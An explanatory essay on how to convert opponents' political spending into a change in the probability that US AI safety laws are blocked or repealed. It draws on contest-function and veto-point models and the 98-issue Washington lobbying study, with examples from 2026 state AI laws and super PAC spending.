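# From Industry Spending to the Probability That AI Safety Rules Are Blocked or Repealed

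## What has to be converted into what

An AI safety law requires developers of powerful AI systems to take precautions against serious harm, or at least to disclose which precautions they take. For example, Utah's 2026 bill HB 286 applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would have required the largest to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In the United States, such rules have so far come from the states, not Congress. Technology companies, their investors and their trade associations have fought many of these rules, and groups that want stricter ones have raised their own money.

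Enacting a law can raise its opponents' spending. A company that ignored a bill while it was pending may hire lobbyists once it has to comply, and donors who see one state pass a law may start funding campaigns against legislators in the next. Anyone deciding whether to back such a law therefore needs to estimate how much a given increase in opponents' political spending would reduce the probability that the law lasts.

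### The target quantity

Induced spending is opposition spending that would not have happened without the policy win in question. Reversal means undoing an enacted rule, whether by repeal, by a weaker replacement, by a court ruling or by preemption, which is a federal law or ruling that makes state rules on the same matter unenforceable. With these terms the quantity to estimate is

P(reversal within T years, with the induced spending) − P(reversal within T years, without it).

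The second term is the baseline probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred states pass the same law and that opponents would spend $10 million against each one over four years regardless. Five of the laws are blocked or repealed, so the baseline probability is 5%. Now suppose that passage provokes opponents into spending $14 million against each law, and six are blocked or repealed. The induced spending is $4 million per law, and it raises the probability by one percentage point. Anyone making an estimate also has to specify whether supporters keep their own budget fixed or spend more in response, since the two assumptions can give different results.

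Total spending is the wrong input for this subtraction, because much of it may have nothing to do with the law. Two networks of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates) fought over AI policy in the November 2026 US midterm elections. Leading the Future, whose backers want light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which favors stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed were running in safe seats and had little record on AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, examined federal election records a week before the vote and found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct expenditures had gone to contested general-election races.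 Spending on a sure winner may earn goodwill but can hardly change who sits in Congress.

Lobbying totals have the same defect. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent 61 percent more on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to a Project On Government Oversight (POGO) analysis reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) places the rise in the context of bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of more regulation. That may well be part of the cause, but a general prospect of regulation differs from one enacted law, and Anthropic's filing alone covered children's online safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centers. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with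 Public First, so an industry total adds together money from opposing sides.

The raw reversal rate, the share of comparable laws that opponents have managed to undo, is no better an answer. It includes laws that would have fallen without any extra spending. In the invented example it is 6 percent, six times the effect of that spending. The rate also depends on what counts as a reversal. In his study of landmark federal laws enacted between 1951 and 2006, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa counted a law as repealed when Congress repealed at least one major provision, according to the political science site Good Authority. A count of complete repeals would be lower.

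The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, shows how much the definition of a successful repeal can matter. Within the law's first decade, opponents brought more than 2,000 legal challenges and over 70 repeal attempts in Congress, yet many of its central provisions remain in place, as Scheffler (2024) recounts in the *Washington University Law Review*. Congress did, however, cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. One researcher could score that history as a failed repeal and another as a partial success, and the number of challenges and repeal attempts wouldn't determine which score is right.

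A reversal rate also needs a time period. LegBranch's *Handicapping the GOP’s Prospects of Repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress* (2015) presents the hazard of repeal for landmark laws enacted since the 1950s, which is the chance that a law still in force will be repealed in the next two-year Congress. The hazard rises for about ten years after enactment, then declines to about 4 percent after forty years. A hazard of 4 percent per Congress adds up to about 18 percent over five Congresses (1 − 0.96^5), so the chance of repeal for the same law depends heavily on the period used. Induced spending that stops after one election would raise the hazard for a Congress or two but not for later ones.

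Nobody observes the same law both with and without the extra money. Close votes help with a similar problem in measuring the effect of winning a vote, because chance plays a large part in whether they pass. The forum post *how long do policy changes matter* summarizes a paper on referendums that barely passed or barely failed. A century later, just under 80 percent of the barely passed policies were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of the barely failed ones. The barely failed group shows what would have happened to the others without passage, so the gap of about 40 points is the effect of winning the vote. This gap doesn't measure the effect of campaign money, but it has the form that estimate needs, which is the difference between two probabilities over the same period.

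### Blocking and reversal

Blocking means preventing a proposed rule from being enacted. A policy win can also induce spending on blocking, since opponents who lost in one state may try harder to stop the next bill. The same subtraction then applies, with blocking in place of reversal. The probabilities of blocking and reversal need separate estimates because enactment changes which side defends the status quo, the policy in force when a fight begins. An opponent of the rule only needs to preserve the status quo before enactment, but has to change it afterwards.

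In 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, went from trying to block a law to seeking one. It opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a committee hearing in March and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. CCIA now argues for a single national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One committee or one veto would have been enough to block the Connecticut bill, whereas a federal statute that preempts state laws has to pass both chambers of Congress.

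Opponents stopped Utah's HB 286 before it became law, which is easier than repealing it afterward. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". A letter costs almost nothing, so a blocked bill isn't necessarily the result of lobbying spending.

Some ways of reversing a law are also harder than others. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* argues that a repeal is harder to pass than a new law partly because its content is fixed in advance. Legislators can only restore the old policy or leave the law alone, so they have little to trade for votes. They have more room to bargain over a weaker replacement or a preemptive federal statute because they can negotiate every clause. Colorado's governor signed a weaker, notice-based replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act in May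 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An estimate that counted only outright repeals could miss the kind of reversal that AI laws have actually faced.

The probability that a rule is blocked needs a stated period, just as the probability that it is reversed does. Many of the referendums that barely failed later passed within a few years or decades, so a blocked bill may only be delayed. Spending that delays a rule for two legislative sessions has less effect than spending that prevents it from becoming law for twenty years.

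### The forms of political spending

"Spending" covers several activities with different purposes, and a dollar may do more in one than in another.

- Direct lobbying pays for staff and hired firms who argue a company's case to legislators and officials already in office. The purpose is to change a bill's wording, its place on the agenda or a few votes. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. Nvidia disclosed $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. Even these official figures are not strictly comparable: Infobae notes that Nvidia reported under a tax-code definition and the other two under the lobbying statute.
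- Contributions to candidates go straight to campaigns, in amounts that federal law caps. Donors hope to keep friendly incumbents in office and to get a hearing from them. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have corporate committees that give to both parties, while Nvidia has none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).
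- Super PAC advertising is an attempt to change who holds a seat. The ads need not mention the donors' cause, and Leading the Future planned to talk about economic opportunity and immigration. There is a second purpose, deterrence. The crypto industry's Fairshake committee set the pattern in 2024, as Sledge describes it: amass a large fund, punish candidates who want regulation and reward allies in both parties.
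- Ballot-measure campaigns pay for signature gathering and advertising in states where voters can enact or repeal statutes themselves. The purpose is to go around the legislature, or to bring it to the table by threatening to.
- Litigation pays lawyers to persuade a court to suspend a law or strike it down. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated decision systems and not with catastrophic risk. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the company's claims, among them that the law compelled speech and regulated conduct outside the state. The US Justice Department joined with an equal-protection claim of its own, as Channel NewsAsia's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported.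 Federal lobbying disclosures do not capture the cost of such a suit.

Most of these forms affect the law only through intermediate steps. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. (Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but his defeat did not repeal the law. The $8 million could have shortened the law's life only if other legislators drew a lesson from it, or if the winner of the seat votes differently on preemption than Bores would have. Each step has its own probability, and the chance that all the necessary steps happen is smaller than the chance of any one of them.

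Lobbying can also take effect sooner than election spending. A lobbyist can affect an amendment within a week, but new members elected with the help of that spending can't vote until they take office. If the estimate covers a period that ends before the next legislature convenes, it will leave out most of what election spending could do.

### Percentage points, odds and log-odds

If the chance of reversal rises from 5 percent to 6 percent, it rises by one percentage point, or 20 percent in relative terms. The two are easy to confuse, and the target quantity here is always in percentage points.

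Most statistical models of political success, however, measure effects as changes in odds rather than in percentage points, because a factor that adds ten points to a 50 percent chance cannot add ten to a 95 percent chance. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 5 percent chance of reversal has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. If some amount of spending doubles those odds to about 0.105, the new probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, 0.105/1.105, or about 9.5 percent. That is slightly less than double the original chance, a gain of about 4.5 points. For a law with a 50 percent chance of reversal, the same doubling takes the odds from 1 to 2 and the probability to about 67 percent, a gain of nearly 17 points.

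Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whatever the starting point. In the models reported in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner 2008), a side's resources, its allies in government and the president's position each add to or subtract from the log-odds of winning. Converting a coefficient from such a model into a change in percentage points requires the baseline probability.

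### Two findings that make the conversion hard

Resources predict outcomes weakly. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues, 2009) found that resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts across 98 federal issues. Existing policy usually survives. Ragusa compared five types of bill over sixty years of Congress and found that repeals were the least likely to become law.

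Extra money may have an effect despite the weak correlation, because spending is often endogenous, which means it depends on how likely a side is to win. If companies spend most when they are likely to lose, their money can help them and still show little relation to who wins. In *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail*, Burstein (2020) observes that researchers who expect advocacy to affect policy more often than not fail to find an effect. He considers two possible reasons: how they measure advocacy and policy, and status-quo bias, the tendency of existing policy to survive attempts to change it. Because most laws survive, there are also few reversals from which to estimate any effect.

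## Formal models of spending, opposition and veto points

Formal models link spending to the probability of winning through a few stated assumptions, so anyone can vary an assumption and see how much the result changes. They do not depend on a large number of past reversals.

### The contest function

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed treating rent-seeking, the use of money or effort to win benefits from a government, as a lottery in which each side's spending buys tickets. The bigger spender has the better chance but can still lose. *Contest Functions*, a survey of such models by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes how economists have since applied his formula to lawsuits, election campaigns, wars and sports.

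Suppose an industry spends x on undoing an enacted law while the law's supporters spend y on keeping it. The industry's probability of winning is

p = kx^r / (kx^r + y^r)

Dividing p by 1 − p gives the industry's odds:

p / (1 − p) = k(x/y)^r

The log-odds are then:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln k + r ln(x/y)

The constant k is the industry's odds of winning when both sides spend the same amount. It reflects status-quo bias, so it tends to be below 1 when the industry wants to undo a law and above 1 when it only has to block one. It also reflects anything else that favors one side regardless of spending, such as public opinion or, in a lawsuit, having the better case.

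The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. When r = 0, spending has no effect and the odds stay at k, and when r = 1, doubling x doubles the odds. Jia and colleagues show that the formula can arise when each side's performance depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the side that performs better wins. A low r then means that the side that spends less often wins through luck.

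Differentiating p gives the effect of one more dollar from the industry:

dp/dx = r p(1 − p)/x

Because x is in the denominator, an extra million dollars has a larger effect in a $2 million campaign than in a $50 million one. The effect also depends on the baseline probability through the term p(1 − p), which equals 0.25 when the baseline is 50 percent and 0.0475 when it is 5 percent. The same small proportional increase in spending therefore adds about five times as many percentage points at the 50 percent baseline. Returns always diminish if r is 1 or less, but they can increase at first if r is larger. From a 5 percent baseline, they increase at first once r exceeds about 1.1.

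### A worked example

In the earlier example, a law has a 5 percent chance of reversal, or odds of 0.0526. If the industry doubles its spending and supporters don't respond, the odds rise by a factor of 2^r. At r = 0.5 that factor is 1.41, so the odds rise to 0.0744 and the probability to 0.0744/1.0744, or 6.9 percent.

If supporters also raise their spending by half, the ratio x/y rises by a factor of 1.33 (2/1.5) instead of 2. At r = 0.5, the odds then grow by a factor of only 1.15, and the probability comes to 5.7 percent.

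| r | Baseline | Industry doubles x, y fixed | Industry doubles x, supporters raise y by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 6.6% |

The supporters' response removes 60 to 65 percent of the industry's gain in every row. If supporters also doubled their spending, the probability would return to 5 percent. We need evidence to estimate both r and how much supporters actually increase their spending in response. The economist Karam Kang's contest model of energy lobbying helps to estimate r.

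The example doesn't need a value for k because the baseline probability already includes its effect. If k stays the same while spending changes, only the proportional changes in x and y matter. Additional spending has diminishing returns. If the industry starts at $10 million, with r at 0.5 and y fixed, the second $10 million adds 1.9 percentage points and the third adds 1.4. The baseline makes a larger difference. If the industry had an even chance of blocking a bill, doubling its spending at the same r would add 8.6 points.

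The formula assumes that the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two budgets, x/y, which is a bad assumption at the extremes. If supporters spend nothing, the industry is certain to win with a budget of one dollar, however strong the status-quo bias. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the ratio form with one in which the log-odds depend on the difference between the budgets, so that a side that spends nothing still has a chance.

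The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters most when budgets are already large. Suppose that, under both forms, raising a $10 million budget to $20 million increases the probability from 5 to 6.9 percent. For an industry already spending $100 million with the same 5 percent baseline, another $10 million raises the probability to 5.2 percent under the ratio form and 6.9 percent under the difference form. The ratio form seems more plausible here because the eleventh $10 million must pay for something that the first ten did not, but this is a judgment about lobbying, not a mathematical result.

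### All-pay auctions

As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the side that spends more always wins and the loser still pays. Extra spending then helps only if it changes which side spends more. Another $10 million does nothing for an industry that already outspends its opponents, but it guarantees a win for one that trails by $1 million.

Fights come closest to this when the person deciding has no strong view and benefits from the spending itself. A plausible case is rival firms competing for a single license or contract with little public attention. Jia and colleagues review a model in which a government chooses between keeping and changing a policy. If the government puts enough weight on interest groups' spending, it may prefer an auction to deciding outright.

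Models in which the higher spender wins fit fights over AI safety laws poorly, because legislators also answer to voters and parties and have opinions of their own. Alex Bores lost his primary even though Public First, which supported him, outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him. Qualifying a ballot measure does have an all-or-nothing step, since a petition that is one signature short fails, but the law sets that threshold and outspending a rival isn't enough to meet it.

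### Veto points

A contest function treats the legislature as a single decision-maker. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) instead starts from the number of votes a bill needs. Ending a filibuster in the US Senate usually takes 60 of 100 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If legislators are ranked from most supportive of a change to most opposed, the pivotal legislator is the one whose vote completes the required majority. If that legislator prefers the status quo, the bill fails.

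Years of spending can change nothing before one election changes a great deal. As an invented example, suppose a federal rule has a strictness of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A simple majority of the Senate wants 2, but the senator who would cast the 60th vote to weaken the rule prefers 8.5. After an election, the senator in that pivotal position prefers 6.5. That senator still prefers 6 to anything weaker, so the rule doesn't change.

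The next election moves the pivot down another two points, to 4.5. The new pivotal senator will accept any rule closer to 4.5 than the current rule at 6, so anything between 3 and 6. The majority can therefore reduce strictness almost to 3, half its current level. The two elections moved the pivot by the same amount but had very different effects, because only the second moved it past the existing rule.

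George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) extends the reasoning to any political system. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Adding veto players, or moving them further apart, shrinks the set of changes that all of them would accept. But a new veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference, so counting institutions can overstate how hard change is. A state whose governor and two legislative chambers want the same thing has three bodies that could stop a bill but, in effect, one veto player. Most state legislatures also pass ordinary bills by simple majority. An AI law may therefore be easier both to enact and to repeal in such a state than in Congress.

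In these models, spending has most of its leverage at the margin of the required majority. Lobbying a firm ally or funding a safe seat does not change the pivotal legislator's position. Replacing one senator near the margin can matter far more, but only if it moves the pivotal position from one side of the status quo to the other. Opponents of a rule can sometimes avoid the need for such a shift by attaching the repeal to a bill that legislators feel they must pass. The pivotal legislator then has to weigh the rule against everything else in the bill.

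The probability of an outcome can change smoothly with spending even though the outcome itself jumps, because nobody knows in advance exactly how many votes will be missing. Suppose extra lobbying can win over two senators, and there is a 4 percent chance that a preemption bill will otherwise fall one or two votes short. The lobbying then adds 4 percentage points to the bill's chance of passing, but makes no difference in the other 96 percent of cases. A contest function can represent this average within one legislative session. It is less accurate across elections, because a new pivotal legislator changes k, which the worked example held constant.

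### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that direct lobbying seldom changes a legislator's mind. Legislators who want to influence a bill have to draft amendments, count votes and win over colleagues, and they lack the time to do this for every issue they care about. A lobbyist who wants the same outcome can supply research, proposed text and information about where other members stand, so the legislator can do more work on the issue.

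Hall and Deardorff compare lobbyists' help to a matching grant. A legislator who receives a finished speech may spend the hours saved on another issue. But if the help increases with the staff time the office commits, the legislator has a reason to shift effort toward the shared cause. This account explains why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to change votes.

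An industry with few legislative allies has few offices to subsidize, and each can absorb only so much help. The industry can't use the same kind of lobbying to reduce its opponents' effort, so the returns on direct lobbying should start to diminish early. A single well-placed ally may still be enough to block a rule, because committee chairs and majority leaders can delay or kill a bill with relatively little effort. Repealing a rule takes a majority, so a lack of allies protects an enacted law more reliably than it protects a bill.

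Lobbying undecided members can also be worthwhile, but Hall and Deardorff list three conditions that must all hold: the legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely to settle the matter, and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination uncommon. Campaigns that stir up voters are another way to influence legislators. A legislator who opposes the industry may keep voting the same way but work less hard on the issue, so that voters find it harder to connect the legislator to an unpopular result.

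This theory does not fit easily with the ratio x/y. In Hall and Deardorff's model, the two sides mostly help different legislators, and each side tends to choose whom to lobby independently of the other. David Austen-Smith and John Wright had argued in 1994 that, on the contrary, groups lobby their own weak allies to counteract the other side. Under the subsidy account, supporters' money can still offset the industry's, but it does so through the work of rival legislators.

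Hall and Deardorff built their theory to explain patterns that researchers had already documented, so its fit with those patterns is only modest support. They left most of its eleven hypotheses for others to test. But if they are right, studies that relate lobbying to roll-call votes will understate lobbying's effect, because much of lobbyists' help goes into drafting and bargaining before any vote.

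### Tullock's puzzle

Tullock pointed out in 1972 that campaign spending looked tiny compared with the value of the policies it was supposed to buy. The contest function gives a benchmark for how much a group should spend. A group that would gain V dollars from winning should keep spending until the last dollar adds one dollar to its expected gain. This happens at x = r p(1 − p)V, where x is its spending and p is its probability of winning. With $1 billion at stake, a 5 percent chance of winning and r = 0.5, the optimal budget is about $24 million. At a 50 percent chance, it is $125 million.

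Actual contributions are often far smaller. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder 2002, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2003) compares the $13.2 million that US defense firms contributed for the 2000 elections with $134 billion in procurement contracts. Its most striking example comes from an earlier study by Thomas Stratmann, which estimated that without the sugar industry's contributions in 1985, the House would have voted against sugar producers by 210 to 203 instead of for them by 267 to 146. On that estimate, about $192,000 in contributions bought more than $5 billion over five years.

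If sugar producers had been choosing the best budget in an evenly matched contest, those figures would imply an r of about 0.00015, which would mean that money hardly mattered. Yet Stratmann's estimate implies that money decided the vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that returns on that scale should have attracted much more money, and legal limits don't explain why they didn't. Only 4 percent of contributions from political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations and pass them on to candidates, came near the $10,000 cap, and 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC.

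They also surveyed nearly 40 articles on whether PAC contributions sway votes in Congress. In three out of four tests, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. A few articles with many tests weigh heavily in that tally because it counts individual coefficients. One article supplies 100 of the roughly 470 coefficients, and only 6 of its 100 are significant. When the results are counted by article instead, 18 of the 34 articles with usable counts found the predicted effect in at least half of their tests. Neither count measures the size of an effect, and many of the studies could not rule out that donors gave to legislators who already agreed with them.

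Their own analysis, which deals with that problem more directly, covers House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, scored from 0 to 100 by how often each member sided with the US Chamber of Commerce. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with that same member in other years, the effect of contributions disappeared. This is good evidence against vote-buying through PACs, but it leaves open whether money affects who wins the seat, which matters a great deal in their data.

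Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that most contributions are a form of participation, closer to giving to charity than to investing. Individuals provided about $2.4 billion of the roughly $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, at an average of around $115 each. Because candidates can raise money from so many people, no single industry has much leverage. Companies may give so that politicians will listen to them. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions in 1997–98, so counting only contributions understates the cost of political influence.

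Tullock gave two answers, which *Where are the Rent Seekers?* (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016) defends. The first is that voters punish open handouts, so politicians deliver favors in disguised and wasteful ways. A city that wants to reward its bus drivers may run nearly empty buses instead of raising their pay. The drivers receive less than the public spends, so they have less to gain from lobbying. The second is that interest groups suffer from free-riding, because a company benefits from a repeal whether or not it helped pay for the campaign.

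Weak opposition can keep spending low as well. In an all-pay auction between sides with unequal stakes, expected total spending does not exceed what winning is worth to the side that values it less. An industry with billions at stake may need to spend only a few million against a group that can't afford more. A credible threat to fund a legislator's challenger can cost even less, since the industry spends nothing if the legislator gives way. In both cases the industry can spend little and still have a large influence, so low spending alone doesn't show that r is low.

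The evidence on contributions also comes from a period with little outside spending. PACs spent about $20 million on independent expenditures in the 2000 elections, less than a fifth of what the two AI super PAC networks spent in 2026.

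## A study of 98 lobbying fights in Washington

Estimating how strongly spending affects the odds of winning requires a large set of policy fights with records of each side's resources and who won. Famous fights make a poor sample because journalists and scholars tend to pick cases in which money seemed to work. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech instead randomly sampled the issues Washington lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002 and followed each one for four years.

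People often cite the book for its finding that the richer side wins only about half the time, but resources have a larger effect in the statistical models in its later chapters, mostly for sides that defend existing policy. The detailed figures come from the manuscript submitted to the publisher in July 2008, but the main counts match the printed book. The Cato Institute's review gives the same numbers of issues, sides and advocates, and UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, gives the same even split between richer and poorer sides.

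### Choosing the issues

Organizations that lobby Congress must file reports on how much they spend and which issue areas they work on. The researchers sampled from these reports, so organizations that filed more of them were more likely to be selected. They then asked an in-house lobbyist at each organization they selected to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. An issue that occupied hundreds of groups was far more likely to enter the sample than one that occupied a single group, but the sample still ranges from permanent normal trade relations with China to the payment of clinical social workers in nursing facilities.

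The researchers used public documents and more than 300 interviews to identify the main participants on each issue, then sorted them into sides. A side is everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together. The 98 issues had 214 sides and 2,221 advocates, about 40 percent of them government officials. Most issues had two sides: challengers, who wanted to change existing policy, and defenders, who wanted to keep it.

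In-house lobbyists rarely handle lawsuits or minor agency rules, so the sample contains few fights that took place only in courts or agencies. The Cato Institute's review compares the book with Marcus Ethridge's argument that interest groups have more influence over agencies than over Congress, and suggests that both could be right. All 98 issues were federal, while most AI safety laws so far are state laws.

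### How often policy changed

After the first two-year Congress, policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues, modestly changed on 13 and significantly changed on 17. Two years later, policy had changed on ten more issues, all significantly, which raised the number of significant changes to 27 and left 58 issues unchanged. Policy changed on 31 percent of the issues in the first Congress and on 15 percent of the remaining 68 in the second. Lobbyists probably spend more time on issues that are close to a decision, which would explain part of the drop.

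The count of 40 changes in four years can't serve as the baseline probability that an AI law is reversed, because it includes new programs, trade agreements and budget increases as well as repeals, and every issue in the sample already had at least one lobbyist working on it. The count also depends on the length of the period. On 62 issues, lobbying began before the first Congress of the study and continued after it. The Progressive Policy Institute objects that four years is too short to judge such efforts, and suggests that policy might have changed on more than half of the issues over a longer period.

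The campaign against a 3 percent federal tax on telephone service illustrates the objection. Telephone companies had nearly 100 groups on their side and no organized opposition (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, *Does Money Buy Power?*, 2007). The House voted to abolish the tax in May 2000 with only two members against, but the Senate did not act before the budget surplus that had made repeal affordable disappeared. Within the study's four years, the campaign failed. Six years after the House vote, following a series of court rulings, the Internal Revenue Service stopped collecting the tax on long-distance calls.

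### The weak correlations

Leech and colleagues' conference paper, an early version of one of the book's chapters, compares each group's resources with whether it got what it wanted. The correlations range from −0.09, for the number of members a group has, to +0.08, for being a business. Even the strongest accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in success. For lobbying expenditure, the correlations range from −0.03 to +0.01. In the 2008 manuscript, the overall range is slightly narrower, from −0.04 to +0.08.

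Groups seldom lobby alone, so the researchers also added up the resources of everyone on a side. A side's total lobbying expenditure correlated with its success at 0.03 to 0.10, depending on how they measured success, and none of these correlations was statistically significant. Having allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials correlated slightly more strongly with success, at 0.10 to 0.18.

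A third comparison measured how often the side with more resources won. The side that spent more on lobbying got its preferred outcome on 52 percent of 64 issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. (Most of the other 34 issues had no active conflict, or had the same outcome for every side.) The researchers argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60 percent. With only 64 issues, the margin of error around the 52 percent figure runs from about 39 to 64 percent, which rules out 80 percent but not 60.

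The comparison also does not account for which side was defending the status quo. If the richer side was often the one seeking change, the difficulty of changing policy could have roughly offset its advantage in money.

The measure of spending is also imprecise, because disclosure reports give an organization's total lobbying expenditure over six months, not what it spent on one issue. A bank that spent $2 million across twenty issues counts as having spent $2 million on each. Errors of this kind usually pull a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation between spending on an issue and winning it could be stronger than the measured one.

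### What the models add

The book's final models compare each side with its opponents and treat defenders and challengers separately. The researchers scored each side's overall resources by averaging ten standardized measures. Two are lobbying expenditure and campaign contributions. The others include the number of lobbyists and recent government officials working for the side, the size of its groups' membership, and their business assets. A side's resource advantage is its own score minus the combined scores of its opponents.

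They then estimated how this advantage affected the log-odds of success, holding constant several obstacles, including the positions of the administration and members of Congress. A side could fail, partly succeed or fully succeed.

| | Defenders of existing policy | Challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Success within two years, resource advantage at the 20th percentile | 76% | 17% |
| Success within two years, resource advantage at the 80th percentile | 94% | 32% |
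| Coefficient after two years (standard error) | 1.24 (0.50) | 0.72 (0.31) |
| Coefficient after four years (standard error) | 0.64 (0.39) | 0.06 (0.22) |
| Number of sides | 63 | 107 |

These effects are much larger than one would expect from the correlations. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile adds 18 percentage points to defenders' chance of success within two years and 15 points to challengers'. The odds of success rise about fivefold for defenders and slightly more than double for challengers.

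A move of that size is a big shift in the balance between two coalitions, and the model doesn't show how much it would cost. An extra $10 million for lobbying would directly raise only one of the ten measures, although some of the money would also pay for more lobbyists and former officials. It wouldn't give an industry more members or larger companies.

### Before and after enactment

An industry that opposes a pending AI safety bill is defending the status quo. If the model applies, moving the industry from the 20th to the 80th percentile of resource advantage cuts the chance that any part of the rule gets through within two years from 24 percent to 6 percent. Even at the 20th percentile, the industry would probably block the whole rule.

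Once the bill is law, the industry becomes the challenger. The same move raises its chance of changing the law within two years from 17 to 32 percent, but after four years the coefficient is close to zero. One explanation is that resources make some changes happen sooner without making them more likely in the long run. If so, induced spending could lead to earlier repeal but have little effect on whether the law is eventually repealed.

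The four-year estimate of 0.06 is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.22, so the true coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.49, and the upper end is two-thirds of the two-year estimate of 0.72. The drop between the two estimates is also largely due to the ten issues on which policy first changed in the second Congress. If well-funded challengers had won a few more of those, the four-year estimate could have been quite different.

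The gap between defenders and challengers is also uncertain. If every fight had exactly two sides, one side's resource advantage would be the other's disadvantage and one side's success would be the other's failure, so both models would give much the same coefficient. The difference must therefore come mostly from the other variables in the models and from issues that did not have exactly two opposing sides, such as the 22 on which several sides wanted change but worked against each other. The two-year coefficients differ by 0.52, which is less than the standard error of the difference, roughly 0.59 if the two samples are treated as independent.

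The study gives firmer evidence that defenders of the status quo have an advantage over challengers. Even at the 20th percentile of resource advantage, defenders succeed 76 percent of the time, while challengers at the 80th percentile succeed only 32 percent of the time. An industry that fails to block a bill loses this advantage, because it becomes the challenger once the bill is law.

However, few of the sampled issues involved a law as new as the AI acts. Most concerned long-standing programs that had already survived attempts to change them. A law that passed narrowly last year may be easier to undo, but the models don't distinguish such laws from older programs.

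### The administration's position

In these models, the position of the president's administration matters more than resources. Defenders have an 88 percent chance of keeping existing policy for two years when the administration isn't pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance when it is. Challengers have a 24 percent chance of success if the administration stays out or supports them, and a 6 percent chance if it defends the status quo.

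The administration actively opposed existing policy on 12 issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them within two years. It defended existing policy on 18 issues, and policy changed significantly on one of them within two years and on three within four years. One of those three was the decision to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where a new president reversed his predecessor's position.

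Several issues in the sample show how this affects rules that industry dislikes. After the November 2000 election, the outgoing Clinton administration issued rules to prevent injuries from physically demanding work. Business groups strongly opposed them, and the Republican Congress revoked them soon after George W. Bush took office, before they went into effect. In 1997, Clinton's Interior Department had limited the land that mines could use for processing ore. Mining companies lobbied Congress to overturn the policy, but by 1999 they had won only an exemption for one proposed mine in Washington State. Bush's appointees later rescinded the policy.

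One costly rule survived the change of presidents. At the end of the Clinton administration, the Environmental Protection Agency cut the sulfur allowed in gasoline by 90 percent. Small refineries in the West expected bankruptcies and lobbied hard for relief, without success. Car manufacturers and environmental groups both supported the rule, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel fuel. Evidently, an industry that would gain from a rule can help protect it from an industry that would lose.

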